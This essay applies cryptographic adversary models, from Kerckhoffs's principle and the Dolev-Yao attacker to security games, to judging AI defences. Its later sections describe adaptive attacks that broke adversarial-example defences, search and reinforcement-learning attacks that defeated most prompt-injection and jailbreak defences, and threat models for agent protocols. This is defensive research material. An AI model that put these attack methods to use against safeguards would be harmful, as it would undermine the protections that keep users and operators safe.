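# Cryptographic adversary models and Kerckhoffs's principle in worst-case reasoning about AI

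## How cryptography describes an attacker

An adversary model is a description of what an attacker knows, can do and can compute, and of what counts as a successful attack. Cryptographers choose a model before they judge a system, then ask whether any attacker who fits it can succeed. This is worst-case reasoning because they judge the system by the most damaging case the model allows, however rare. The practice began with rules for nineteenth-century military ciphers and took mathematical form between the 1940s and the 1980s. Researchers in machine learning and AI alignment have since adopted it to judge AI systems.

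Suppose an eavesdropper wants to read a bank's payment orders. The eavesdropper might know the cipher's design and have a year of old traffic, but not know the current key. They might only be able to listen, or they might also be able to alter messages in transit, or even get the bank to encrypt texts of their choosing. Their computing power could be one laptop, every computer on Earth for a century, or unlimited. The winning condition might be to recover the key, to read one order, or just to tell a large payment from a small one.

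Changing one of these can change whether the same cipher counts as secure. The one-time pad combines a message, bit by bit, with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that a listener with unlimited computing power learns nothing from the result except the message's length. But an attacker who can alter traffic can change the message without reading it. Flipping a bit of the ciphertext (the encrypted text) flips the same bit of the message, so anyone who knows where the amount appears in a payment order can alter it. A claim that the one-time pad is secure is therefore incomplete unless it names the adversary model.

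### Kerckhoffs's principle and the key

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a professor of German in Paris, published *La cryptographie militaire* in two parts in early 1883. The telegraph had greatly increased the number of messages that armies needed to protect, and an enemy could capture a codebook on the battlefield. Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a field cipher. One, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The next, a related requirement, is that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will.

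Shannon's version, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), is "the enemy knows the system". Shannon thought this assumption was pessimistic and therefore safe, but realistic in the long run, because enemies eventually discover how systems work. A former official of the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the security researcher Steven Bellovin that the agency's computer security center assumed serial number 1 of any new device went straight to the Kremlin.

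Something still has to be secret, or the intended recipient would have no advantage over the enemy. Kerckhoffs's principle confines the secret to the key because a key is small, random and replaceable. A 128-bit key fits in sixteen bytes, which are easier to guard than every copy of a machine. Because the key is drawn at random, an enemy can't work it out by reconstructing human choices, as they could with a design, and the defender can count exactly how many guesses the enemy faces. The owner of a leaked key only needs a new key, but everyone would need new equipment if security depended on a design that leaked.

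Kerckhoffs's principle requires only that a system remain secure if its design is disclosed. Designers can still keep the design secret as an extra layer of protection, as governments often do with the ciphers that protect classified traffic. Publishing a design also helps because outsiders find weaknesses that the designers missed.

A 128-bit key has $2^{128}$ possible values, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. An attacker who tries $10^{18}$ keys a second needs $3.4 \times 10^{20}$ seconds to try them all, which is about $10^{13}$ years, or nearly 800 times the age of the universe. (On average the right key turns up halfway through.) *Contrary to popular superstition, AES 128 is just fine* calculates that the entire Bitcoin mining network, which is roughly a thousand times faster, would take about 9 billion years to search the keys of AES-128, the most widely used form of the standard cipher AES.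 Each added bit doubles the attacker's work, but the user hardly notices the longer key. AES scrambles the data in fourteen rounds with a 256-bit key and ten with a 128-bit key, so the defender does some 40 percent more work while the attacker's search grows by a factor of $2^{128}$. A number like key length, which increases the attacker's work far faster than the defender's, is called a security parameter.

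That arithmetic assumes that trying keys is the best available attack, and a better method can invalidate it. In July 2026 Anthropic published an AI-found attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that nobody had yet deployed. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the attack still takes exponential time but roughly halves the scheme's bits of security. A scheme designed for 128 bits would then take only $2^{64}$ steps to break, which the searcher above would finish in 18 seconds. Doubling the parameter restores the margin but makes the scheme larger and slower. AES has fared better so far. Live Science's *AI found a weakness* describes an AI-found attack on a version of AES-128 with seven rounds instead of the full ten.

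### The Dolev-Yao attacker

Two parties who want to prove their identities to each other follow a protocol, a fixed exchange of messages, which an attacker may be able to exploit even if the cipher is unbreakable. Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao modeled such attacks in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983). Their attacker controls the whole network and can read, block, replay and forge messages. The attacker is also a legitimate user with their own keys, who can start conversations with other users and may be contacted by them in good faith.

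Dolev and Yao treated messages as formal terms, meaning expressions built out of names, keys and random numbers, where a real network carries strings of bits. The protocols in question use public-key encryption, in which anybody can encrypt a message for Bob with Bob's public key $K_B$ but only Bob holds the private key that opens it. Write $\{m\}_{K_B}$ for the message $m$ encrypted in this way. In the now usual form of the model, the attacker starts with every public key, every name and their own private key, adds every message that crosses the network, and may then apply these rules as often as they like:

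- split a pair $(x, y)$ into $x$ and $y$, or join $x$ and $y$ into a pair;
- encrypt any known term under any public key;
- open $\{m\}_{K_X}$ if, and only if, they hold the private key of $X$;
- invent fresh random numbers, though never guess anyone else's.

The attacker can do nothing else, and this restriction amounts to assuming that encryption is perfect. Without the right key, the attacker can copy and forward a ciphertext but cannot learn anything about its contents or alter them. The advantage is that security then depends on whether any sequence of steps allowed by the rules gives the attacker the secret, and a computer can search for such a sequence.

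Gavin Lowe's attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol is the classic demonstration. Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published the protocol in 1978 to let Alice and Bob confirm each other's identity. Each contributes a nonce, a random number used once. Leaving aside the steps that fetch public keys, Alice sends Bob her nonce and name encrypted under his public key, $\{N_A, A\}_{K_B}$. Bob answers with $\{N_A, N_B\}_{K_A}$, and Alice returns $\{N_B\}_{K_B}$. Each reply shows that its sender could decrypt the previous message. Only Alice and Bob should then know both nonces.

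In 1995 Lowe showed how a dishonest user, here called Mallory, can run two sessions at once and pass for Alice.

1. Alice opens an ordinary session with Mallory by sending $\{N_A, A\}_{K_M}$.
2. Mallory opens the message, encrypts its contents again for Bob, and sends Bob $\{N_A, A\}_{K_B}$ under Alice's name.
3. Bob replies to the supposed Alice with $\{N_A, N_B\}_{K_A}$. Mallory intercepts this but cannot open it.
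4. Mallory forwards it to Alice unchanged, as if it were the reply in her session with Mallory.
5. Alice finds her own nonce inside, as she expected, takes $N_B$ for Mallory's number, and returns $\{N_B\}_{K_M}$.
6. Mallory opens that, learns $N_B$, and sends Bob $\{N_B\}_{K_B}$.

Bob now believes that he is talking to Alice, and Mallory knows both secret numbers. If Bob is a bank, Mallory can order a transfer out of Alice's account. The rules above allow every step. Mallory does not need to break the encryption, because Alice, following the protocol exactly, decrypts the one message that Mallory cannot.

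Lowe's repair adds Bob's name to the second message of the protocol, which becomes $\{B, N_A, N_B\}_{K_A}$. At step 5 Alice would then find Bob's name where she expected Mallory's, and stop. Mallory cannot swap the names without decrypting the message. The flaw had stood for seventeen years in a protocol of three short messages that specialists had studied closely. It becomes visible once one considers that the attacker may be an insider. In a follow-up paper Lowe used a model checker, a program that explores all the states a small system can reach. It found the same attack automatically and found none on the repaired version.

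If a search in the Dolev-Yao model finds an attack, that is strong evidence that the protocol is insecure, because the attack usually works in practice. Finding no attack is weaker evidence that the protocol is secure, because real ciphertexts are numbers, and an attacker can do arithmetic on them that the model's rules don't describe. For example, in the textbook form of RSA, a public-key scheme, the ciphertext of $m$ is $m^e \bmod N$ for a public exponent $e$ and modulus $N$. Anyone can multiply it by $2^e$ to get a valid encryption of $2m$ without knowing $m$. If an auction encrypted its bids this way, a rival could double a sealed bid.

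### Security games

Cryptographers needed a definition of what it means for a cipher to hide a message from attackers who compute on the bits themselves. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave one in 1982 and published a full version, *Probabilistic Encryption*, in 1984. Under their definition, a scheme fails if an attacker can learn anything about the message, even a single bit such as whether it reads "buy" or "sell".

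Cryptographers now usually express this as a security game, a defined contest between a challenger and an attacker in which winning stands for breaking the system. The chosen-plaintext version runs like this:

1. The challenger generates a random key of length $n$.
2. The attacker submits any messages they like and receives their encryptions. In a public-key scheme the attacker simply gets the public key and encrypts at will.
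3. The attacker names two messages of equal length, $m_0$ and $m_1$.
4. The challenger tosses a fair coin to choose $b = 0$ or $b = 1$, and hands over an encryption of $m_b$.
5. The attacker may ask for further encryptions, and then guesses $b$. A correct guess wins.

Step 2 gives the attacker a lot of power, but codebreakers have had that power in wartime. In 1942, American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese naval messages stood for Midway. They arranged for the garrison there to radio an unencrypted report that it was short of fresh water, and soon read an encrypted Japanese message saying that AF was short of water.

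Blind guessing wins half the time, so what counts is the attacker's advantage,

$$\mathrm{Adv} = \left|\Pr[\text{win}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

The definition uses an absolute value because an attacker who is reliably wrong can become reliably right by reversing every answer. A deterministic scheme, such as textbook RSA, always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, so the attacker can ask for the encryption of $m_0$, compare it with the challenge, and win every time, with advantage $\tfrac12$. Encryption therefore has to use fresh randomness, which is why Goldwasser and Micali's paper is titled "Probabilistic Encryption".

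No practical scheme can reduce the advantage to zero, because an attacker might guess the key. The definition therefore requires only that the advantage be negligible in the security parameter $n$, meaning that for every polynomial $p$, it falls below $1/p(n)$ once $n$ is large enough. For example, $2^{-n}$ is negligible, but $1/n^{10}$ is not. The attacker may be any randomised algorithm whose running time is bounded by a polynomial in $n$. Even if the attacker repeats an attack polynomially many times, the advantage stays negligible, because a negligible function multiplied by a polynomial is still negligible.

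A scheme meets the definition if every polynomial-time attacker has negligible advantage, including attackers whose methods nobody has yet invented. Testing against known attacks cannot establish this. Cryptographers instead use a reduction, which shows how to convert any successful attacker into a fast algorithm for a mathematical problem they believe to be hard. If the problem is in fact hard, the scheme meets the definition.

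Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme illustrates the idea. Let $N$ be the product of two large secret primes. A number is a square modulo $N$ if it is the remainder when some $r^2$ is divided by $N$. Anyone who knows the primes can easily tell whether a number is a square modulo $N$. Without the primes, nobody knows an efficient way to tell for numbers that pass a certain quick screening test. The public key consists of $N$ and a non-square $z$ that passes this test. To encrypt a bit, the sender picks a random $r$ and sends $r^2 \bmod N$ for a 0 or $z r^2 \bmod N$ for a 1.

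Suppose an attacker wins the game against this scheme with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$. We take a number $z$ that passes the screening but whose type is unknown, put it in the public key, and play the challenger. If $z$ is a non-square, the attacker faces the real scheme and wins with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$. If $z$ is a square, then 0 and 1 both encrypt to random squares, so the challenge contains no information about $b$ and the attacker wins with probability exactly $\tfrac12$. We can therefore tell which type $z$ is from how often the attacker wins. If telling the two types apart is hard, $\varepsilon$ must be negligible. The argument assumes nothing about how the attacker works, so it applies to all attackers.

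### What a proof leaves open

A reduction covers only the moves allowed in its game. In the game above, the challenger returns only ciphertexts, but a real device also takes time, draws current and gives off heat. Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that timing alone can expose a key. A simple implementation of RSA decryption processes the private key bit by bit and performs an extra multiplication whenever a bit is 1, so an attacker who times many decryptions can work out the bits one after another. Such leaks, called side channels, don't disprove the theorem, because it assumes an attacker who can't measure them.

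Cryptographers can sometimes extend a model to cover an attack it left out, but only after someone has thought of that attack. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher decrypted RSA traffic by sending a server about a million altered ciphertexts and noting which ones it rejected as badly formatted. Cryptographers had already defined a stronger game, in which the attacker can obtain the decryption of any ciphertext except the challenge, and security in that game became the standard requirement for public-key encryption.

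The other opening is the reduction's assumption that some problem is hard. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, or that telling squares from non-squares is. Some beliefs of this kind were shown to be false in October 2026. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the complexity theorists' blog Computational Complexity, reproduces a two-year-old draft on why people trusted them. For 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, the main reason was that many people had tried and failed to beat the standard $n^2$ algorithm by a polynomial factor. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) gives an algorithm that runs in time $n^{1.9992}$.

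The more important conjecture to be refuted was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies every clause of a logical formula whose clauses have three variables each. Trying every assignment takes $2^n$ steps. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, mentions a 1985 algorithm that reduced this to about $1.618^n$. Under ETH, such improvements have a limit: for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case.

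There is no such floor. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic posted its own a day later. According to Anthropic (2026), in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler argument within about a month. Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026): for a formula with $m$ clauses,

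$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent eventually drops below any fixed fraction of $n$, which ETH ruled out. The running time is still far above any polynomial, and it remains open whether 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm, or equivalently, whether P equals NP.

There is no direct consequence for deployed encryption. The standard security arguments for RSA, elliptic curves and AES do not assume ETH. They could hardly have relied on it alone, because ETH was a claim about the hardest formulas, and a cipher has to be hard to break for nearly every key. A subexponential attack also does not by itself make a cryptosystem insecure. Subexponential factoring algorithms have existed for decades, which is why RSA keys are thousands of bits long while AES keys can be 128.

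An attacker could still try to write "find the AES key" as a 3-SAT formula and run the new algorithm on it. But the formula needs a variable for nearly every intermediate bit of the computation, which means thousands of variables for a 128-bit key. Fortnow makes the same point about the travelling salesman problem in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), where the translation into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the new algorithm gains nothing. The algorithm's advantage also grows very slowly with the number of variables, $n$. If the hidden constant in the exponent is 1, for illustration, and logarithms are base 2, the bound at ten thousand variables is no better than trying every assignment, and the exponent does not fall to half of $n$ until $n$ reaches $2^{256}$. Fortnow expects that no version of the algorithm will beat the solvers in practical use.

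In theory, the refutation rules out fully exponential security for any family of ciphers whose circuits grow only in proportion to the key length $n$. Key recovery for such ciphers becomes a 3-SAT problem with proportionally many variables, so for any constant $c > 0$, an attacker needs fewer than $2^{cn}$ steps when the key is long enough. The refutation also removes the support for many lower bounds that theorists had derived from ETH, though those bounds may still be true.

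Cryptographers have reason to worry about the quality of the evidence that factoring is hard. The belief that P differs from NP is supported by a structural argument, since a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP. No such argument exists for factoring, whose presumed hardness, like that of 3SUM, rests mostly on failed attempts to find a fast algorithm, nearly all of them by humans. However, RSA depends on a weaker assumption than the conjectures that have been refuted. Those specified an exact exponent or an exponential rate, whereas RSA needs only that factoring remain infeasible by a wide margin at the key lengths in use.

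In late November, Anthropic published a result closer to deployed systems: a theoretical attack on structured lattices, the mathematical problems behind most of the new encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the company believes the work has no practical consequences for today's systems but lowers long-term confidence in such lattices. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US government bodies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. They did not name the systems, and the NSA's guidance left the lattice standards unchanged. Ben-Sasson (2026) notes in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* that the lattice attack would need a quantum computer vastly more powerful than any in existence. Ben-Sasson, whose company builds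 on a rival approach, wants systems designed so that their owners can switch algorithms without rebuilding everything else, much as Kerckhoffs wanted correspondents to be able to change their key.

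## What the attacker knows: Kerckhoffs's principle in machine learning

A classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy that looks the same to a human viewer. Researchers call such a copy an adversarial example. Formally, it is an input $x'$ that the classifier gets wrong and that lies within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of an ordinary input $x$. A common rule lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, show a picture of a tabby cat that a neural network recognises with 48 percent confidence. After they add faint noise, the network labels it a mosquito net with 99.99 percent confidence.

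Language models have similar weaknesses. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model produces what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party plants text in material that the model reads, such as an email, and the model follows the text as an instruction.

Adversarial images are easiest to find with white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model's parameters. The attacker can then compute a gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error fastest. The attacker changes the image slightly in that direction and repeats the process. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs.

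### How the rule took hold

Until about 2017, researchers usually tested a new defence only against existing attacks. A defence can pass such a test by making the gradient useless to the attacker, even though the adversarial examples still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on this effect. Some cleaned up each image with a step that has no usable gradient. Because this step barely changed the image, the attackers ran it normally but computed the gradient as if it changed nothing. Others altered each image at random, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, within the limits that the designers had set for an attacker.

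Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples generated during training, did not rely on spoiling the attacker's gradients. Its designers' claims stood, but the network classified only 47 percent of attacked images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) cites Kerckhoffs for the rule that designers should assume the attacker has complete knowledge of how the defence works. Designers should therefore try to break their own defence with adaptive attacks, which are built to defeat that particular defence. Researchers tuned existing attacks to earlier defences, so the failure of those attacks against a new defence is weak evidence that it works. The rule is also useful to people who don't expect an attacker. If a system fails once in a billion random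 cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the failure, whereas someone who searches for it as an attacker would may find it.

Kerckhoffs allowed correspondents a secret key, and Carlini and colleagues likewise allow a defence to hold a small secret. The defence's designers must show that the secret can plausibly be kept, and they need an efficient way to replace it if it leaks. An attacker must also be unable to extract any information about the secret by querying the system. A defence that adds the same random vector to every output fails this last condition, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the output they expected from the one they received.

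Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet all three conditions. By the time an attacker learns anything about one draw, the defence has discarded it, and the next draw is independent. The attacker may know the distribution but not the draw. However, an acceptable secret may still give little protection. The averaging attack of 2018 needs only the distribution, because

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla_x f(t(x))],$$

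where $t$ is the random change and $f$ the classifier. Goldwasser and Micali's encryption also uses fresh randomness, but as far as anyone knows, averaging over many ciphertexts does not help an attacker who lacks the secret primes. A classifier has to give the right answer on nearly every draw, so the draws have a great deal in common, and an attacker can exploit that.

### The record since 2018

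Designers adopted the rule quickly. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They broke all thirteen recently published defences they examined, almost all of which had passed such tests. One defence kept only the largest activations in each layer of a network, so slight changes to the input made the output jump unpredictably. The attackers smoothed out the jumps by averaging over 20,000 small variations of each image, and accuracy under attack fell from 50 percent to 0.16 percent. The designers had often reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without adapting it to their own system.

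Tramèr and colleagues slightly overstated the case when they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) introduced a tool that assembles attacks from reusable parts. On ten of the 24 defences tested, the tool found between 3 and 51 percent more adversarial examples than the best standard test suite, and on the rest it did about as well or better.

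When attention moved to language models, the old habit returned. Researchers mostly tested defences on fixed lists of known jailbreaks and injections, or with generic attack programs on small budgets. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested twelve such defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They used four families of attack:

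- gradient methods, which use the model's internals to adjust a prompt;
- reinforcement learning, in which a second language model proposes prompts and learns from the scores they receive;
- search, in which a language model repeatedly modifies a pool of candidate prompts and a program keeps the best;
- human attackers, recruited through an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

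For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work. The table gives the highest success rates for the automated attacks in their main results.

| Approach | Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Special wording in the prompt | Spotlighting | over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
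| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A check that the attacker is assumed not to know | Data Sentinel | over 80% |
| | MELON | 95% |

Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks, succeeded against Spotlighting as little as 1 percent of the time, while the search attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. The 1 percent figure comes from a model that its developers had already trained to resist injections. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the success rate rose from 28 percent with the fixed attacks to 99 percent with the search attack. The search attack was less effective against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, where the rate rose from 0 to 47 percent, compared with 75 percent when the model had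 no added defence. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would overcome GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

The human attackers did better than the search program. For each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded on 69 percent. The comparison favours the humans, since many people attempted each combination and the program had a single run. The study showed that a wide range of defences fail, but it left out those that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack would fail by design in most of the chosen tasks.

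Some designers still do not test against an attacker who knows the defence. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that inserts punctuation into each prompt, at positions it has learned, before a language model receives it. Across 33 models and 22 types of jailbreak, the share of responses in the most harmful band fell from 49.8 to 26.9 percent. The researchers distinguish an attacker who is unaware of the defence, one who knows that some defence is present, and one who knows the exact rule. They tested only the first, claim no robustness against the last, and say that this omission is common in work on such defences. The omission matters because the rule is fixed and identical for all 33 models, so an attacker who learned it could test prompts offline until one worked.

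Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, did run the harder test, giving the attacker full access to both the model and the jailbreak detector. One earlier detector caught almost none of the jailbreaks, while their own caught 85 percent on Vicuna-7B, a small open model. They designed the attack on their own detector themselves, as most of the designers in the 2020 study had, so outsiders may well find attacks that lower that figure.

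### Defences with a literal key

Machine learning can perhaps borrow the secret key from cryptography, as well as Kerckhoffs's principle. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) proposed shuffling the pixels of every image in a secret order, both in training and in use. The attacker may know the design and the training data and may see the classifier's answers, but does not have the key. Taran and colleagues conceded that an attacker who could see the shuffled images would easily discover the key. They also wanted each classifier, such as the one in each self-driving car, to have its own key.

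The method worked on small greyscale images of digits and clothing, but shuffling a whole photograph destroys too much of the information the classifier needs. AprilPyone and Kiya measured the method's accuracy on unattacked images at 65 percent on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network reaches 95 percent, and at 10 percent on the much larger ImageNet collection.

Their own version divides the image into small blocks and applies the same keyed change to each. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020), which introduced the shuffling variant, gives the number of possible keys as $n!$ for a block of $n$ values. A block of four by four pixels with three colours has 48 values, and $48!$ is about $2^{203}$, far more than the $2^{128}$ keys of AES-128. The best variant, which encrypts pixel values instead of shuffling them, kept 91 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10,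 while an adversarially trained network kept 46 percent.

Two years later Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, reduced the shuffling variant's accuracy from 97 percent to zero without finding the key. They kept the trained classifier unchanged, since the designers had assumed an attacker might obtain its weights. They replaced the secret shuffle with a new first stage, which they trained until the combination labelled the public training images correctly. Adversarial examples computed on this substitute also fooled the real system.

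The size of the key space didn't matter, because the attacker never had to search it. A cipher's key is meant to be the only practical way to get from the ciphertext to the message. But a classifier is meant to give answers that people already know, so anyone with labelled pictures can train a replacement for the missing part. The shuffling defence arguably met the condition that queries must not reveal the secret, but still failed. Replacing its key also requires retraining the model.

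Rusu and colleagues built their own keyed defence, in which a 64-bit secret controls a more complicated transformation. It held up better, keeping about 35 percent accuracy under one standard limit on the attacker's changes and 61 percent under another, but they do not claim it is robust. They also tried 100,000 random keys. The classifier was 93 percent accurate with the right key, while wrong keys averaged about 30 percent and reached as high as 57 percent. Random guessing among the ten classes would give 10 percent. A wrong key therefore still gives a partly working system, unlike a wrong AES key, which decrypts to gibberish.

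### Why model weights make a poor key

A model's weights make a poor key, even if the company keeps them secret. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and every server that runs the model needs access to the weights. They are also not random in the way a key is, since they result from training on data that other developers can often approximate. Replacing them means training the model again.

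Even then, the new weights might not stop the old attacker. Both Taran et al. and Rusu et al. note that adversarial examples built on one model often fool another trained on similar data. In the tests of the 64-bit defence, examples computed on 23 other models cut its accuracy from 93 to 37 percent.

An attacker may not need a second model either. Google does not publish the weights of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but when the model had no added defence, the search attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded on every AgentDojo task they tried, with a median of 13 queries. Secret weights can't serve as a key, but secrecy still has value because attackers without the weights can't compute the gradient or retrain the model to drop its refusals.

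### Is the assumed attacker realistic?

Some researchers object that real attackers do not behave like this. Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons should offer at least one convincing real example where those rules apply. Apruzzese and colleagues stated their view in the title of a 2022 paper, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues worked with industry and could not identify an attacker who computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that an outsider cannot see the gradients of a deployed intrusion detector, and that defences against gradient attacks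 bring a low return for their cost.

This is a fair objection to many security claims. Carlini and colleagues themselves call the usual limit on pixel changes highly restrictive and a poor match for real threats. They also accept that a spam filter whose users cannot inspect the model needs a different test from a self-driving car's vision system.

But testers use gradients mainly to find out quickly whether adversarial examples exist. A real attacker can find some of the same examples more slowly. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses the objection by describing an attacker who makes random changes and keeps the best. A worst-case test measures the defence, and a weak tester would make the defence look better than it is, so Nasr and colleagues give their attackers ample computing power. They accept that a defence may rely on the amount of computation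 needed to break it, as encryption does, but they do not count a few days on rented processors as enough.

For language models, the assumption of a knowledgeable attacker also matters less than the objection suggests. MELON, one of the twelve defences, runs an agent a second time with a hidden dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions both times. On Llama 3.3 70B, a search attack succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacker knew nothing about this check, and 95 percent when the attacker had full knowledge of it. Entrants in the competition also broke MELON, without knowing whether a defence was present.

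However, a worst-case result is a poor guide to how many attacks a defence will stop. In the competition's MELON challenge, at most 2.4 percent of submissions succeeded on any of the six models. An operator who wants fewer incidents may care more about that number than about the best attack, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. But one successful attacker could publish the method, and others could copy it.

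The objection is also stronger in machine learning than in cryptography because robustness has larger drawbacks. AES users get an enormous security margin for a little extra computation. In the comparison by AprilPyone and Kiya, the adversarially trained network classified 84 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95 percent for an undefended one, and still got more than half of the attacked images wrong. An operator who expects only crude attacks could reasonably decide against adversarial training, as long as they don't describe the system as secure against anyone who studies it.

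## What the attacker can do and what counts as a break in AI systems

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as an email account or a web browser, so that it can act for a user. Agents reach their tools and each other through protocols such as MCP, the Model Context Protocol. The Dolev-Yao attacker, who controls the network but cannot break encryption, is a natural starting point for judging these protocols. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, start there and give the attacker three more powers:

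- **Prompt injection.** Here the planted text arrives in a tool's output.
- **Capability inflation.** Tools and agents advertise what they can do in a list called a manifest. The attacker forges or exaggerates one to gain access they shouldn't have.
- **Delegation amplification.** An agent that has received a permission from another agent passes on more than it was given.

Inflated manifests and amplified delegation fit the old framework well. Signing manifests is ordinary cryptography, and a program can check in every state of a protocol that the permissions $A$ hands to $B$ are a subset of $A$'s own. Like Lowe, Zheng and Zhang used a model checker. They tested five agent protocols against eleven security principles and found violations in 33 of the 55 combinations. Some of these are gaps in a specification, such as the lack of any limits on delegation in A2A, a protocol that agents use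 to hand each other tasks. They also found that a bridge between two protocols can create new attacks, such as an injection that arrives through MCP and widens a delegation in A2A.

Prompt injection fits the Dolev-Yao model less well, because that model assumes honest participants handle every message by fixed rules. Lowe's attack fools Alice, but an analyst can say in advance what she will do with any message, so a computer can search all the possibilities. A language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text, and no fixed rule determines which parts it treats as instructions. A model checker can include a step in which the language model follows the injected text, but it can't work out from the text whether that step will happen.

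### Assuming that the model obeys

One solution is to analyze security without predicting what the model will do. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, lets the attacker choose which text the model obeys and asks whether the program around the model is still safe. This assumes that the model is about as bad as it could be, whereas Dolev and Yao assumed that the encryption was perfect and looked for faults in the rest of the system.

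The method applies to agents that plan before they act. A trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed list of steps before the agent reads any untrusted text. The model does the language work within those steps, such as summarising an email. An ordinary program, called the monitor, allows or refuses each tool call.

Dongol defines a break by comparing the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but a model that never obeys untrusted text. A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker sends the same content, the user's secrets differ, and the attacker sees different results. The agent is relatively secure if the reference agent can also leak every pair of secrets that the real one can. Forbidding all leaks would be too strict, because a calendar assistant is supposed to tell people when its user is free. An injected instruction that makes the assistant send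 a password reset code is a break, but one that makes it send the user's calendar is not, because a genuine meeting request would have had the same result.

The threat model has three axes:

- **Observation.** The attacker may see only the messages that reach them, or also their timing, or also the monitor's refusals.
- **Control of the model.** The attacker chooses which text the model treats as an instruction and when the model obeys it.
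- **Injection.** An obeyed instruction may make a single tool call, run a whole program, or corrupt an answer that the plan uses later.

A defence can be secure against one attacker and leak information to another who can observe more. Suppose the user must approve the exact wording of each reply. An injected message can go out only if it matches the approved reply, so an attacker who sees only messages learns nothing. But the matching message goes out one step early, and an attacker who can time it learns that the secret equals the approved reply. The timing is a side channel, like the one Kocher used against RSA.

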